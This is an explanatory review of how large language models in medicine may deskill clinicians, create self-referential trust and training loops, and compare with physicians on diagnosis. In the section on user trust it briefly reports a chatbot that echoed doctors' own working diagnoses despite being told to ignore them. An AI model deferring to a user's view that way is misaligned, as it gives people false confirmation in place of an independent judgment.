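# Large language models, professional deskilling and self-referential trust loops

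## What deskilling and self-referential loops are

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through reduced practice. A self-referential loop forms when a system's output becomes part of the evidence people later use to judge or improve that system. Both are now concerns with large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Professionals use LLMs to draft, summarise, advise and diagnose, and both problems can occur in a single routine hospital case.

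A man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. An LLM uses the triage note and test results to draft an assessment of probable acid reflux and a plan to discharge him with medication. The doctor finds the draft sensible, changes a phrase and signs it, and it becomes the patient's record. A year later, the hospital measures the model's accuracy by counting how often its drafts match the diagnoses on file, or the vendor uses the same files to train the next version. Either way, the signed note serves as the correct answer, though the model wrote most of it.

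The doctor in this case did not work out a diagnosis and so got no practice at it, and the record was no longer independent of the model. A single case like this does little harm, and the draft may well have been right. Over thousands of cases, though, the doctor may lose diagnostic skill from lack of practice, and the files may come to reflect the model's outputs more than the patients' illnesses. Whether these two processes also reinforce each other is disputed.

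### What can happen to a skill

The vocabulary comes from medical education. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling and mis-skilling. Never-skilling is failing to develop an essential competence because a tool did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong judgment or habit from a tool's errors or biases. A cardiologist who could once interpret a difficult heart tracing alone and no longer can has been deskilled. A resident who has had a machine's interpretation beside every tracing since medical school may never have developed that skill. Another resident may have learned from the machine to dismiss a pattern that matters, and she will do so with confidence.

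Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that never-skilling can affect senior doctors as well as junior ones. Doctors recognise a disease using an "illness script", an organised memory of how it presents. A senior physician facing a disease she has never seen is a novice for that disease, and if the software supplies the answer before she has tried to find it, the script may not form. Mis-skilling can also happen at any stage of a career. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, describe a physician whose documentation work improves with an LLM even as she grows dependent on it for complex diagnosis.

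Upskilling, the opposite of deskilling, is a gain in what a person can do unaided after working with a tool. A lawyer who writes better contracts with an LLM has upskilled only if she also writes better contracts without it. In an interview for *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026, *Nature*), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who perform at a high level because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves.

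"Deskilling" is used loosely, which causes confusion. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first describes a reduction in the skill that a task requires, which is a change in the job, and then the erosion of independent clinical reasoning, which is a change in the person. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* quotes a definition based on reduced opportunities to exercise a skill, which is a cause of the loss rather than the loss itself. A job can come to require less skill while the person doing it keeps all their abilities. Here, "deskilling" always means a person's loss of skill.

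Only unassisted performance, meaning how well someone does the task without the tool, can therefore show any of these changes. A clinician using the software may do as well as ever, or better, while her own ability declines. Greengrass adds, from research on learning, that the effort that makes a task harder can also make the learning last, so a smooth performance with help is poor evidence of how much the person learned.

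To demonstrate deskilling, researchers must test the same people with the tool switched off, before and after they adopt it, and preferably follow a similar group that never adopts it. To demonstrate never-skilling, they must compare trainees who learned with the tool to trainees who learned without it. For mis-skilling, they must check whether the mistakes people make unaided match the tool's. A single low score can't distinguish a doctor who has forgotten a skill from one who never learned it, because both will fail. Greengrass predicts that the forgotten skill will come back faster on re-exposure, an effect that memory researchers call savings. Nobody has yet confirmed this prediction for clinical AI.

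### Practice, supervision and earlier automation

*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises the usual account of why people would lose a skill when they hand over a task. They practise less, leave mental work to the tool (which psychologists call cognitive offloading), and shift from performing the task to supervising it.

The classic account of deskilling concerns industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered operators who monitor an automated process and take over when it goes wrong. These operators retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting on the plant and seeing the result. They mostly don't retain classroom instruction without practical exercises. Physical skill fades too, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when they have to take over, even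 though taking over requires more than average skill.

Bainbridge thought that watching a machine would not keep its operator sharp. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers also install the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She also reported a worry, now called never-skilling, that later generations of operators would lack the experience of running plants by hand, which the operators of her day relied on to monitor them.

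Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, into a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. Instrument scanning and control handling held up well, although only two pilots ever practised with all the flying aids off. Navigation held up much less well. Without the computer that tracks the route, seven pilots misplaced the point at which to break off a landing approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigational error. The researchers also falsified each pilot's altimeter without warning. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

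Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that people keep their cognitive skills better when they follow along with the automation. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers cannot establish it, and the study had no earlier scores from the same pilots, so it could not measure a loss. The difference between manual and cognitive skills does fit a 1971 experiment, in which pilots stopped flying for four months and lost mainly their cognitive skills.

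Manual skills can also fade without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument landing. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

Lenharo recounts an example from office work, a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Diagnosis, legal analysis and accounting resemble the pilots' navigation more than their handling of the controls. If the aviation results carry over, which is uncertain, the skills that LLMs take over are the kind that fade sooner.

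### The training loop and the trust loop

So much for the doctor. The record can go wrong in two ways, and it is worth keeping them apart.

In a training loop, developers train a model on data that earlier models wrote or influenced. The vendor who retrains on signed notes has started such a loop. The feared result is model collapse, in which models repeatedly trained on model-generated data lose variety and accuracy, with rare cases lost first.

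A trust loop can run without any retraining. Users accept the model's outputs, and the accepted outputs become the record. The model then looks right when it is checked against that record, so users trust it more. The hospital whose analysts counted matches between drafts and files has a loop of this kind. It would continue even if the model stayed the same for ten years, because the files used to judge the model change as users accept its drafts.

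Suppose that a model is right in a share *a* of cases, that doctors catch and correct a share *c* of its errors, and that they never overturn a correct draft. The model then agrees with the final record in *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) of cases, and the record is correct in *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. If the model is right 80% of the time and doctors catch half its errors, agreement is 90% and 90% of the records are correct. If doctors catch only one error in ten, agreement rises to 98%, but the share of correct records falls to 82%. The model looks better because doctors correct fewer of its errors, even though it is still right only 80% of the time.

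In principle, the remedy is an independent label, which is a record of the correct answer made by someone who hasn't seen the model's output, such as a biopsy result from a pathologist who never saw the draft. Sometimes the correct answer emerges without anyone looking for it. A patient with chest pain may return the next day with a heart attack, for example, and someone will correct his file. Errors that surface late, at another hospital, or not at all remain on file as successes.

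Trusting a model can still be reasonable. A doctor who rechecked every line of every draft would save no time, and some drafts will be better than her own. She needs calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. Trusting too much leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over contrary evidence. Greengrass describes two forms: omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission, where wrong advice replaces a correct judgment. A trust loop damages calibration because it corrupts the figures that a careful user would consult.

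### What language models change

Much of this history concerns machines that do one narrow task. A flight computer follows a route, and computer-aided detection (CADe) marks suspected growths during a colonoscopy. The best-known clinical finding on deskilling concerns CADe, which is image software and not a language model. A single LLM can summarise a chart, draft the discharge letter, answer the patient's message and propose a diagnosis, so a professional who relies on it may lose practice in several skills at once.

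The form of the output also matters. Xu and colleagues describe older decision support as giving a discrete result, such as a 78% risk of sepsis, and leaving the physician to work out what it meant for the patient. An LLM gives a full account, with causes, alternatives and a plan. A physician who receives it before thinking about the case checks that account instead of forming her own hypotheses. Xu and colleagues suspect that this narrows the range of diagnoses she considers, a hypothesis to be tested by comparison with physicians who think first and consult the model afterwards. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, likewise hold that fluent output encourages deference in a way that fixed-output tools do not.

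A language model's output can also be harder to check than an instrument reading. A pilot who doubts an altimeter can look at another one, but a doctor who doubts a paragraph of clinical reasoning may have to retake the history, look up the evidence and think the case through, which is the work the model was meant to save. Asking the model to explain itself does not remove this work because, as Greengrass points out, the explanation also has to be evaluated and may not reflect how the system reached its answer. Bainbridge's operators had the advantage of working with a process whose rules somebody had written down.

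These are good reasons to expect that LLMs will affect skill differently from an autopilot, and perhaps more, but they are not measurements. Xu and colleagues concede that the evidence on deskilling and never-skilling consists largely of conceptual argument, one-off observations and simulations, and that few studies follow clinicians over time.

### Professional use in 2026

Adoption has outpaced that evidence. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the association reported that 81% use AI in their practices. The survey report describes this figure as "awareness or use", and it includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The firmer figure is the 72% who had brought at least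 one AI tool into their work, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though the questionnaire's list of tools also grew.

The survey covers AI of every kind and does not single out LLMs, but the commonest uses are text work of the sort that LLMs do:

| Use in practice | Physicians, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
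| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 17% |

More physicians, then, use AI to write records than to make diagnoses. If that holds for LLMs, model-written text may be entering patients' files faster than models are taking over doctors' reasoning, and the loops would be further along than the deskilling. But the figures are counts of physicians, not of notes or decisions, so they do not measure how much of any record a machine wrote.

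Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% already used AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were seriously concerned that current students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while only 28% were seriously concerned about losing their own. That second figure was 35% among physicians in their first ten years of practice.

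## The case that trust, skill and data decline together

The physicians in that survey worried about people's skills. Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024) argued in *Large Language Models and User Trust* that the models could also get worse, over the same period and partly for the same reason. Their article, published as a "Viewpoint" in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is an argument about LLMs in health care and contains no new data.

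The argument has six steps:

1. LLMs learn mostly from human writing and become accurate enough that clinicians trust them.
2. Clinicians who trust a model check its output less and do less of the work themselves.
3. With less practice they lose skill, and students who delegate the work never build it.
4. Meanwhile, people use models to write papers, teaching materials and patient summaries, and this text makes up a growing share of what developers train new models on.
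5. Models trained on it lose variety, and their biases become more entrenched.
6. Accuracy falls, by which time clinicians can no longer notice.

The part about people is close to Bainbridge's account of plant operators, but the part about data is new, because pilots' trust in an autopilot doesn't make it worse.

If clinicians noticed that a model had become less accurate, they would trust it less and check it more, and the decline would slow. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI-based decision support, includes this correction. Clinicians see how cases turn out, and the outcomes raise or lower their trust. The decline can continue only if this correction fails. It might fail if clinicians lose the skill to recognise a wrong diagnosis, because reading one would then not lower their trust in the model.

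A hospital that checks drafts against signed records could also miss the decline. If a model is right in 90% of cases and doctors correct half of its errors, 95% of its drafts will match the records. If the model's accuracy later falls to 80% and doctors correct only one error in ten, 98% will match, and an analyst would report that the model had improved.

Choudhury and Chaudhry don't make this calculation, and they discuss the training loop but not the trust loop. Adding the trust loop strengthens their argument because it explains why the hospital wouldn't catch what its doctors miss.

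### The figure

Choudhury and Chaudhry illustrate the argument with a three-panel figure. In the first panel, clinicians' trust in AI rises from time T1 to Tn while their skills decline. In the second, training data changes from mostly human-written to increasingly AI-generated. In the third, model accuracy rises at first, while models learn from a mixture of sources, until it reaches a tipping point that the authors call the "self-referential zone". Accuracy then falls, just as users enter the "user deskilling zone".

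These curves plot a conjecture. They are not based on measurements of trust, skill or accuracy, and T1 to Tn do not stand for particular years, so the figure does not show when the tipping point would come or how far accuracy would fall after it.

The argument is also hard to refute because the accuracy curve rises at the start. Choudhury and Chaudhry rightly conclude that the performance of LLMs today does not guarantee their performance tomorrow, but this also means that good results today do not count against their argument. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency triage, recommending tests and managing cases. That result is equally consistent with a model on the rising part of the curve and with there being no tipping point.

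### Whether users can check, and whether they will

Clinicians' trust has two parts in this account: whether they are able to check a model's output and whether they are willing to.

A user's ability to catch a model's errors depends on expertise. A specialist who gives routine work to a model can compare the result with clinical standards and correct it. Choudhury and Chaudhry contrast her with a general practitioner who sees an unusual case of psoriasis and asks an LLM for the diagnostic criteria and treatment. A correct answer helps him a great deal, but he asked because he lacks expertise in dermatology, so he may not recognize a wrong one.

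An experienced doctor may be able to find an error but not look for one, because the model has been right so often before. A hospital that bought the model to save time also has little reason to encourage close checking. Choudhury and Chaudhry accept that the right amount of trust varies with the task, and that a diagnosis demands more trust than a summary of notes.

If doctors are unwilling to check a model's output, a hospital can require a second look, and a frightening mistake may have the same effect. But years of not checking could leave them unable to check, which is much harder to fix.

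Choudhury and Chaudhry expect blind trust in a model to affect a doctor differently depending on whether the model agrees with her. If it supports her first diagnosis, they expect confirmation bias, in which she gives too little weight to later findings that point elsewhere and considers fewer alternatives. If it contradicts her, they expect what they call precautionary bias, in which she doubts her own expertise and adopts the model's answer as the safer choice. Either way, she does not use her own judgment to test the model. They draw on earlier research into automation bias and do not measure how often doctors using LLMs behave this way.

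A chatbot's agreement with a doctor may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025), an extract from a *New Yorker* article, describes an experiment in which doctors gave a chatbot their working diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. The chatbot's analysis frequently followed the doctor's diagnosis, even though it had been told to ignore it. Doctors who used the chatbot were still more accurate than those who didn't, but such agreement partly reflects the doctor's own opinion, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

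### Limits that the authors set

Choudhury and Chaudhry are more cautious in their text than in their figure. They call the feedback loop "theoretical at this stage" and say the self-referential problem had not yet appeared in health care when they wrote.

They also do not claim that LLMs will deskill practicing doctors, whose long training and experience they consider a solid foundation. They are more worried about never-skilling, in which medical students delegate their learning to a model. Those students might one day have to review a chart by hand when the system fails. In the opinion article *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, the physician Bedard makes the same distinction from her own practice. She is confident in her own mastery of the work but anxious about her students and residents.

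This limit seems to conflict with the first panel of the figure, where clinicians' skills fall steadily as trust rises. The two are compatible if the curve follows the profession over decades, with skill declining slowly as skilled doctors retire and less skilled ones replace them. But if model-written text damaged models within a few years, most of today's experienced doctors would still be at work and able to notice. Skill and data would therefore decline together only if the data also deteriorated slowly or experienced doctors stopped checking.

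The third limit concerns models built for medicine, such as Google's Med-PaLM. Developers of these models can select their training data and control its quality, which Choudhury and Chaudhry think would reduce the degradation. But they expect the models to entrench the clinical approaches and schools of thought that prevailed when the developers collected the data. Suppose that most doctors at that time preferred one of two reasonable treatments. The model would recommend it, doctors would follow the recommendation, and their notes would make the preference look better established than it was. Nobody would see accuracy fall, because the model would still be right by the standards of the day. Choudhury and Chaudhry therefore expect something closer to stagnation for medical models than to the falling curve in their last panel.

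### What later writers add

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people who depend on a model to do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves, and as a result become worse at judging how much to trust it. The paper contrasts this with losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators, which are highly reliable and replace only one well-defined skill. An LLM is not yet reliable across all the tasks people give it, and it could weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together, which are the abilities people need to evaluate what it tells them.

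Ibrahim and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with an LLM produced less varied ideas and converged on similar phrasing, even after they lost access to it. If clinicians respond the same way, a note that a doctor writes alone may still show the model's influence, and developers would not fully restore the variety of their training data by removing every machine-written document.

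The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad told Rosenbluth, in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, that "this is a two-way process": people give AI the inputs that affect its output, and it seems to affect their behaviour as well. He was discussing a Polish study of CADe, so his remark is not evidence about language models. But he adds a point missing from the original argument, that medical software can become less accurate simply because its surroundings change. Even different overhead lighting, he says, can disrupt an image tool. He also asked, "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" Accuracy could therefore fall while users lose the ability to notice, even if models did not learn from their own output.

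Doctors may not notice their own decline either. Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that a loss of skill can be obvious in data from thousands of procedures, but he doubted that individual doctors would be aware of it.

The people who build the models may also be overlooking deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for work on different kinds of harm. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, 10 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. They found no papers on deskilling in any of the four years they searched. Technical documents for seven developers' models contained similarly little about these threats. A keyword search will miss papers that discuss the same problem under another name, such as overreliance, so the true numbers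 are probably higher.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons for the neglect, and acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies prioritize the harms that regulation covers and the problems that put customers off. Researchers prefer problems that are easy to identify and where they expect quick progress, and academic research tends to follow industry's lead. The point about identification seems the most persuasive, because an evaluator can find a violent or false statement by reading one output, but cannot tell from any single output that a user is losing a skill. Their case is about over-reliance and dependence, however, and doesn't support the claim that model-written text will degrade the models.

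Germenis uses "ontological deskilling" for a different way expertise can fail, in which doctors have difficulty mainly because the disease categories they learned fit poorly with the ones they now have to use. The term applies where lack of practice, missing information or bad software advice does not adequately explain the difficulty. Precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular and other data to choose their treatment, is changing the established categories. After treatment for a blood cancer, for example, standard criteria may indicate remission while a sensitive molecular test still detects malignant material. A haematologist who learned to distinguish disease from remission still has that skill, but she cannot use it to determine whether this patient is ill, at risk of relapse or in need of treatment.

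"Deskilling" is a misleading name for this, since the haematologist could still pass any test of her old skills with the software switched off. But she may have no basis for checking or disputing some of the new patient groups, because they come from algorithms that predict an outcome without giving a cause. Germenis treats generative AI as peripheral to his argument and proposes the concept as a way of directing attention, not as a measure. The concept adds a second reason why a competent doctor might miss an error, but it explains little about LLMs or their training data.

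Other writers have repeated the original argument without testing it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, says the loop may happen. Ibrahim and colleagues go further and cite Choudhury and Chaudhry to call deskilling a "documented" risk in health care, although that 2024 article shows only that the two researchers considered deskilling likely.

### What clinicians fear

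Many clinicians share the concern. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, surveyed a panel of doctors, nurses and patients for its *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The company's summary, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, reports that 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the report defined deskilling to include both a decrease in skills and a reduced ability to identify inaccuracies. A respondent who worried about only one of these could still have answered yes.

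Other surveys give quite different figures. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors in the American Medical Association's survey were at least mildly concerned about skill loss. In the same survey, 76% said that AI improved their ability to care for patients. Diagnostic Imaging describes a survey in which only 39% of respondents expressed concern about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

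None of these percentages measures skill. Clinicians may overestimate or underestimate their own abilities, and the surveys generally cover all kinds of AI, so the results combine fears about LLMs with fears about image software. Reassuring answers have the same weakness. In a Philips survey reported in eMarketer's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*, 65% of health professionals said they had corrected AI-generated misinformation. That suggests many of them still notice errors, but they could not report the ones they missed.

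### Claims that can fail separately

Each step in the argument is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. The claim about skill combines two claims, that experienced staff lose their skills and that newcomers fail to build them, and the second could be true without the first. A further claim is that these two declines happen together.

| Claim | It fails if |
|---|---|
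| Accuracy earns trust, and trust reduces checking | Clinicians keep checking, or bad outcomes soon lower their trust |
| Experienced clinicians lose skill through lack of practice | Their unassisted performance holds up after years of use |
| Newcomers who learn with a model do not build the skill | They perform as well unaided as those who learned without one |
| Clinicians become unable to notice a model's errors | They go on catching errors at the same rate |
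| Model-written text fills the training data | Developers retain enough human-written and independently labelled data |
| Models trained on that text lose variety and accuracy | New models do as well as old ones, including on rare diseases |
| Skill and accuracy fall at the same time | Models get worse while enough skilled clinicians remain to notice |

If the claims about data are wrong, doctors could still lose their skills while the models keep improving. Patients would then be at risk during outages and wherever the models still made mistakes. If the claims about skill are wrong, models could still deteriorate, but competent doctors would have a good chance of noticing and could stop relying on them. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, says in the Longreads extract that medicine is in serious trouble if the tools remain imperfect and people lose the ability to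 work without them.

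## The case that skills will change without lasting harm

Choudhury and Chaudhry treat the loss of clinical skill as a step towards harm, but some doctors think a skill can disappear safely once a tool has made it unnecessary. A related view is that the outcome is still open, and hospitals can keep the skills they need if they choose and use their tools well.

### Skills that medicine has already given up

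Robert Wachter responded to the Polish study of CADe by asking whether the loss of skill matters. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the Spanish version of the article that quotes Ahmad, Wachter says that new technologies have often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Doctors in the eighteenth century examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do.

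Tanner reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, once worried about younger surgeons who were training on laparoscopic and robotic operations, which use small incisions. He feared that they could not cope if a complication required open surgery. "They don't know how to open the abdomen," he remembered thinking. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology has improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery.

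Chehade's example is stronger than the stethoscope example because patients' lives could depend on the skill he worried about. By his account, the younger surgeons did lack that skill, which makes this a case of never-skilling, and the need for it then shrank as technology improved. But this is one surgeon's recollection, with no complication rates. He says "many" complications, not all, and does not say what happened to patients before the technology improved.

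The evidence about calculators is more systematic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at arithmetic operations and problem solving. It also cites a meta-analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That is only an association, and people in good cognitive health may use more technology. Habitual users of satellite navigation, however, had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Margondai and colleagues conclude that the record of earlier tools mostly favours the optimists, but that generative AI might differ because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storage and calculation.

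### What patients gain from image software

Any skill loss has to be weighed against what patients gain, and the best evidence of gains comes from image-analysis software, not language models. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading. Among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

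A higher count could mislead if dangerous cancers were still missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18) showed that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better. Specificity, the share of women without cancer the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

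The fall in workload helps hospitals that cannot find enough radiologists, but it also gives radiologists much less practice at reading mammograms, which is the supposed cause of deskilling. Sánchez found only one study, the Polish study of colonoscopy, that directly measured clinicians' unassisted performance after they had used AI.

In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, Repici and colleagues found an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 54.8% with computer-aided detection (CADe) and 40.4% without it. Wang and colleagues, with 1,058 patients, found rates of 29.1% and 20.3%. The extra growths in Repici's trial were mostly smaller than 10 mm, and neither team measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. Margondai and colleagues cite a contrary result from Ladabaum and colleagues (2023), who tested the same class of software in a pragmatic trial (one run under ordinary working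 conditions) and found no detection benefit.

The more CADe raises detection, the more skill loss is tolerable. Suppose endoscopists use CADe in a share *p* of colonoscopies, where it raises their ADR by *G* percentage points, while their ADR in the rest falls by *L* points through lost skill. Overall detection improves if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is 6 points, roughly the fall in the Polish study, Repici's gain of 14.4 points outweighs the loss once doctors use CADe in more than about 29% of procedures. With Wang's gain of 8.8 points, the threshold is about 41%. With no gain, as in Ladabaum's trial, CADe cannot offset the lost skill however often doctors use it.

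This calculation combines results from very different places and counts every patient with an adenoma equally, so the thresholds are only illustrative. It does show that the obsolescence argument holds only if the tool helps in ordinary practice and doctors have it nearly all the time.

### Language models against physicians

With language models, the optimists rely mainly on evidence about diagnosis. The Harvard-led study that Tanner described appeared in *Science* in April 2026. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported six experiments. In one, OpenAI's o1-preview answered questions about managing five patients and scored a median of 86%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. In another, graders gave its written reasoning a perfect score on 78 of 80 tasks, compared with 28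 of 80 for attending physicians.

Other results were less conclusive. On six older diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97% and physicians scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance. The model was also not significantly better at naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

The experiment with real patients tested a related model, o1, on the records of 79 people from a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each proposed diagnoses at three stages of the visit. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. By admission, the gap between o1 and the better physician had narrowed to about four percentage points. Two other physicians graded the answers blind, and for more than 80% of them said they couldn't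 tell whether a human or a machine had written the answer.

The comparison covers only part of a doctor's job. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur himself warned, in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model could make the right diagnosis but still recommend unnecessary tests that put the patient at risk.

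Newer models have also done well. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested four of them alongside a medical product called Doctorina and eight physicians in Poland on 150 simulated primary care consultations. Each had to question the patient before giving a diagnosis and a plan, which physicians then rated.

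| Respondent | Correct first diagnosis | Tests ordered (0–100) | Initial treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The patients were synthetic, three of the eight physicians were still in training, and several of the researchers work for a medical AI company. Nkansah and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, but the AI did worse than expert physicians. The reviewers judged 76% of those studies to be at high risk of bias.

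Microsoft has published the most dramatic comparison, using its MAI-DxO software, which simulates a panel of clinical experts. Its preprint reported that the software diagnosed 304 difficult published cases with 80 to 85.5% accuracy, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai and colleagues discount this result because the physicians were generalists who were not allowed the search engines and colleagues they would consult at work. The study has since passed peer review, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, now reports that the software was more than twice as accurate as the physicians, compared with about four times in the preprint.

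In tests closer to ordinary care, AI and physicians have been more evenly matched. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's chatbot AMIE took histories from primary care patients before their appointments, and its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to the physicians'. The physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. A doctor watched every conversation, ready to interrupt. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations had to be stopped, although the monitors noted one hallucination and clarified clinical points in five cases.

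*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* reports that MIRA, an agent that orders tests and treatments by itself, performed at or above physician level on more than 500 emergency cases. But MIRA worked in a simulated record system, and its simulated patients repeated histories from existing clinical notes, so a clinician had already taken each history.

The best models now seem to beat generalist doctors on many written cases. There is much less evidence that they beat experts, or that their advantage holds with real patients.

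### Where design and use come in

Even a model that beats doctors may not improve the work of a doctor who uses it. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, access to GPT-4 did not measurably raise physicians' scores. Sánchez suspects that image tools help more because their output is easier to check. An endoscopist can look at the patch of bowel that CADe marks and decide, but checking a language model's diagnosis means redoing much of the reasoning.

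Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it supports the view that outcomes depend on design. For example, a hospital could use a language model to point out an abnormal result that the doctor has not addressed, and leave the diagnosis to her. Outcomes also depend on how doctors use the system. Sánchez describes a doctor who forms her own hypotheses before consulting it and treats its answer as one more piece of evidence. She would keep practising diagnosis and still benefit from the software.

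Margondai and colleagues argue that people should move from producing the work to specifying, verifying and overseeing it. They concede that this shift is visible in experiments but barely visible in labour-market data. At a health conference in New York, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain. Chehade is optimistic that people will find solutions if they recognise that they have to work towards them.

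This position is difficult to refute, which is a weakness. If doctors at one hospital lose a skill, defenders of the position can always say that the hospital chose the wrong design. To make their claim testable, they would have to say in advance which designs preserve skill, and then test clinicians without the tool.

### What unassisted skill is for

Chehade's surgeons could do without open surgery because they had another way to handle the complications. Anyone arguing that unassisted diagnosis is obsolete in the same way has to say what doctors still use it for. They need it to diagnose patients when the tool is unavailable, to catch the tool's errors, and to supply independent labels. A better model affects each of these needs differently.

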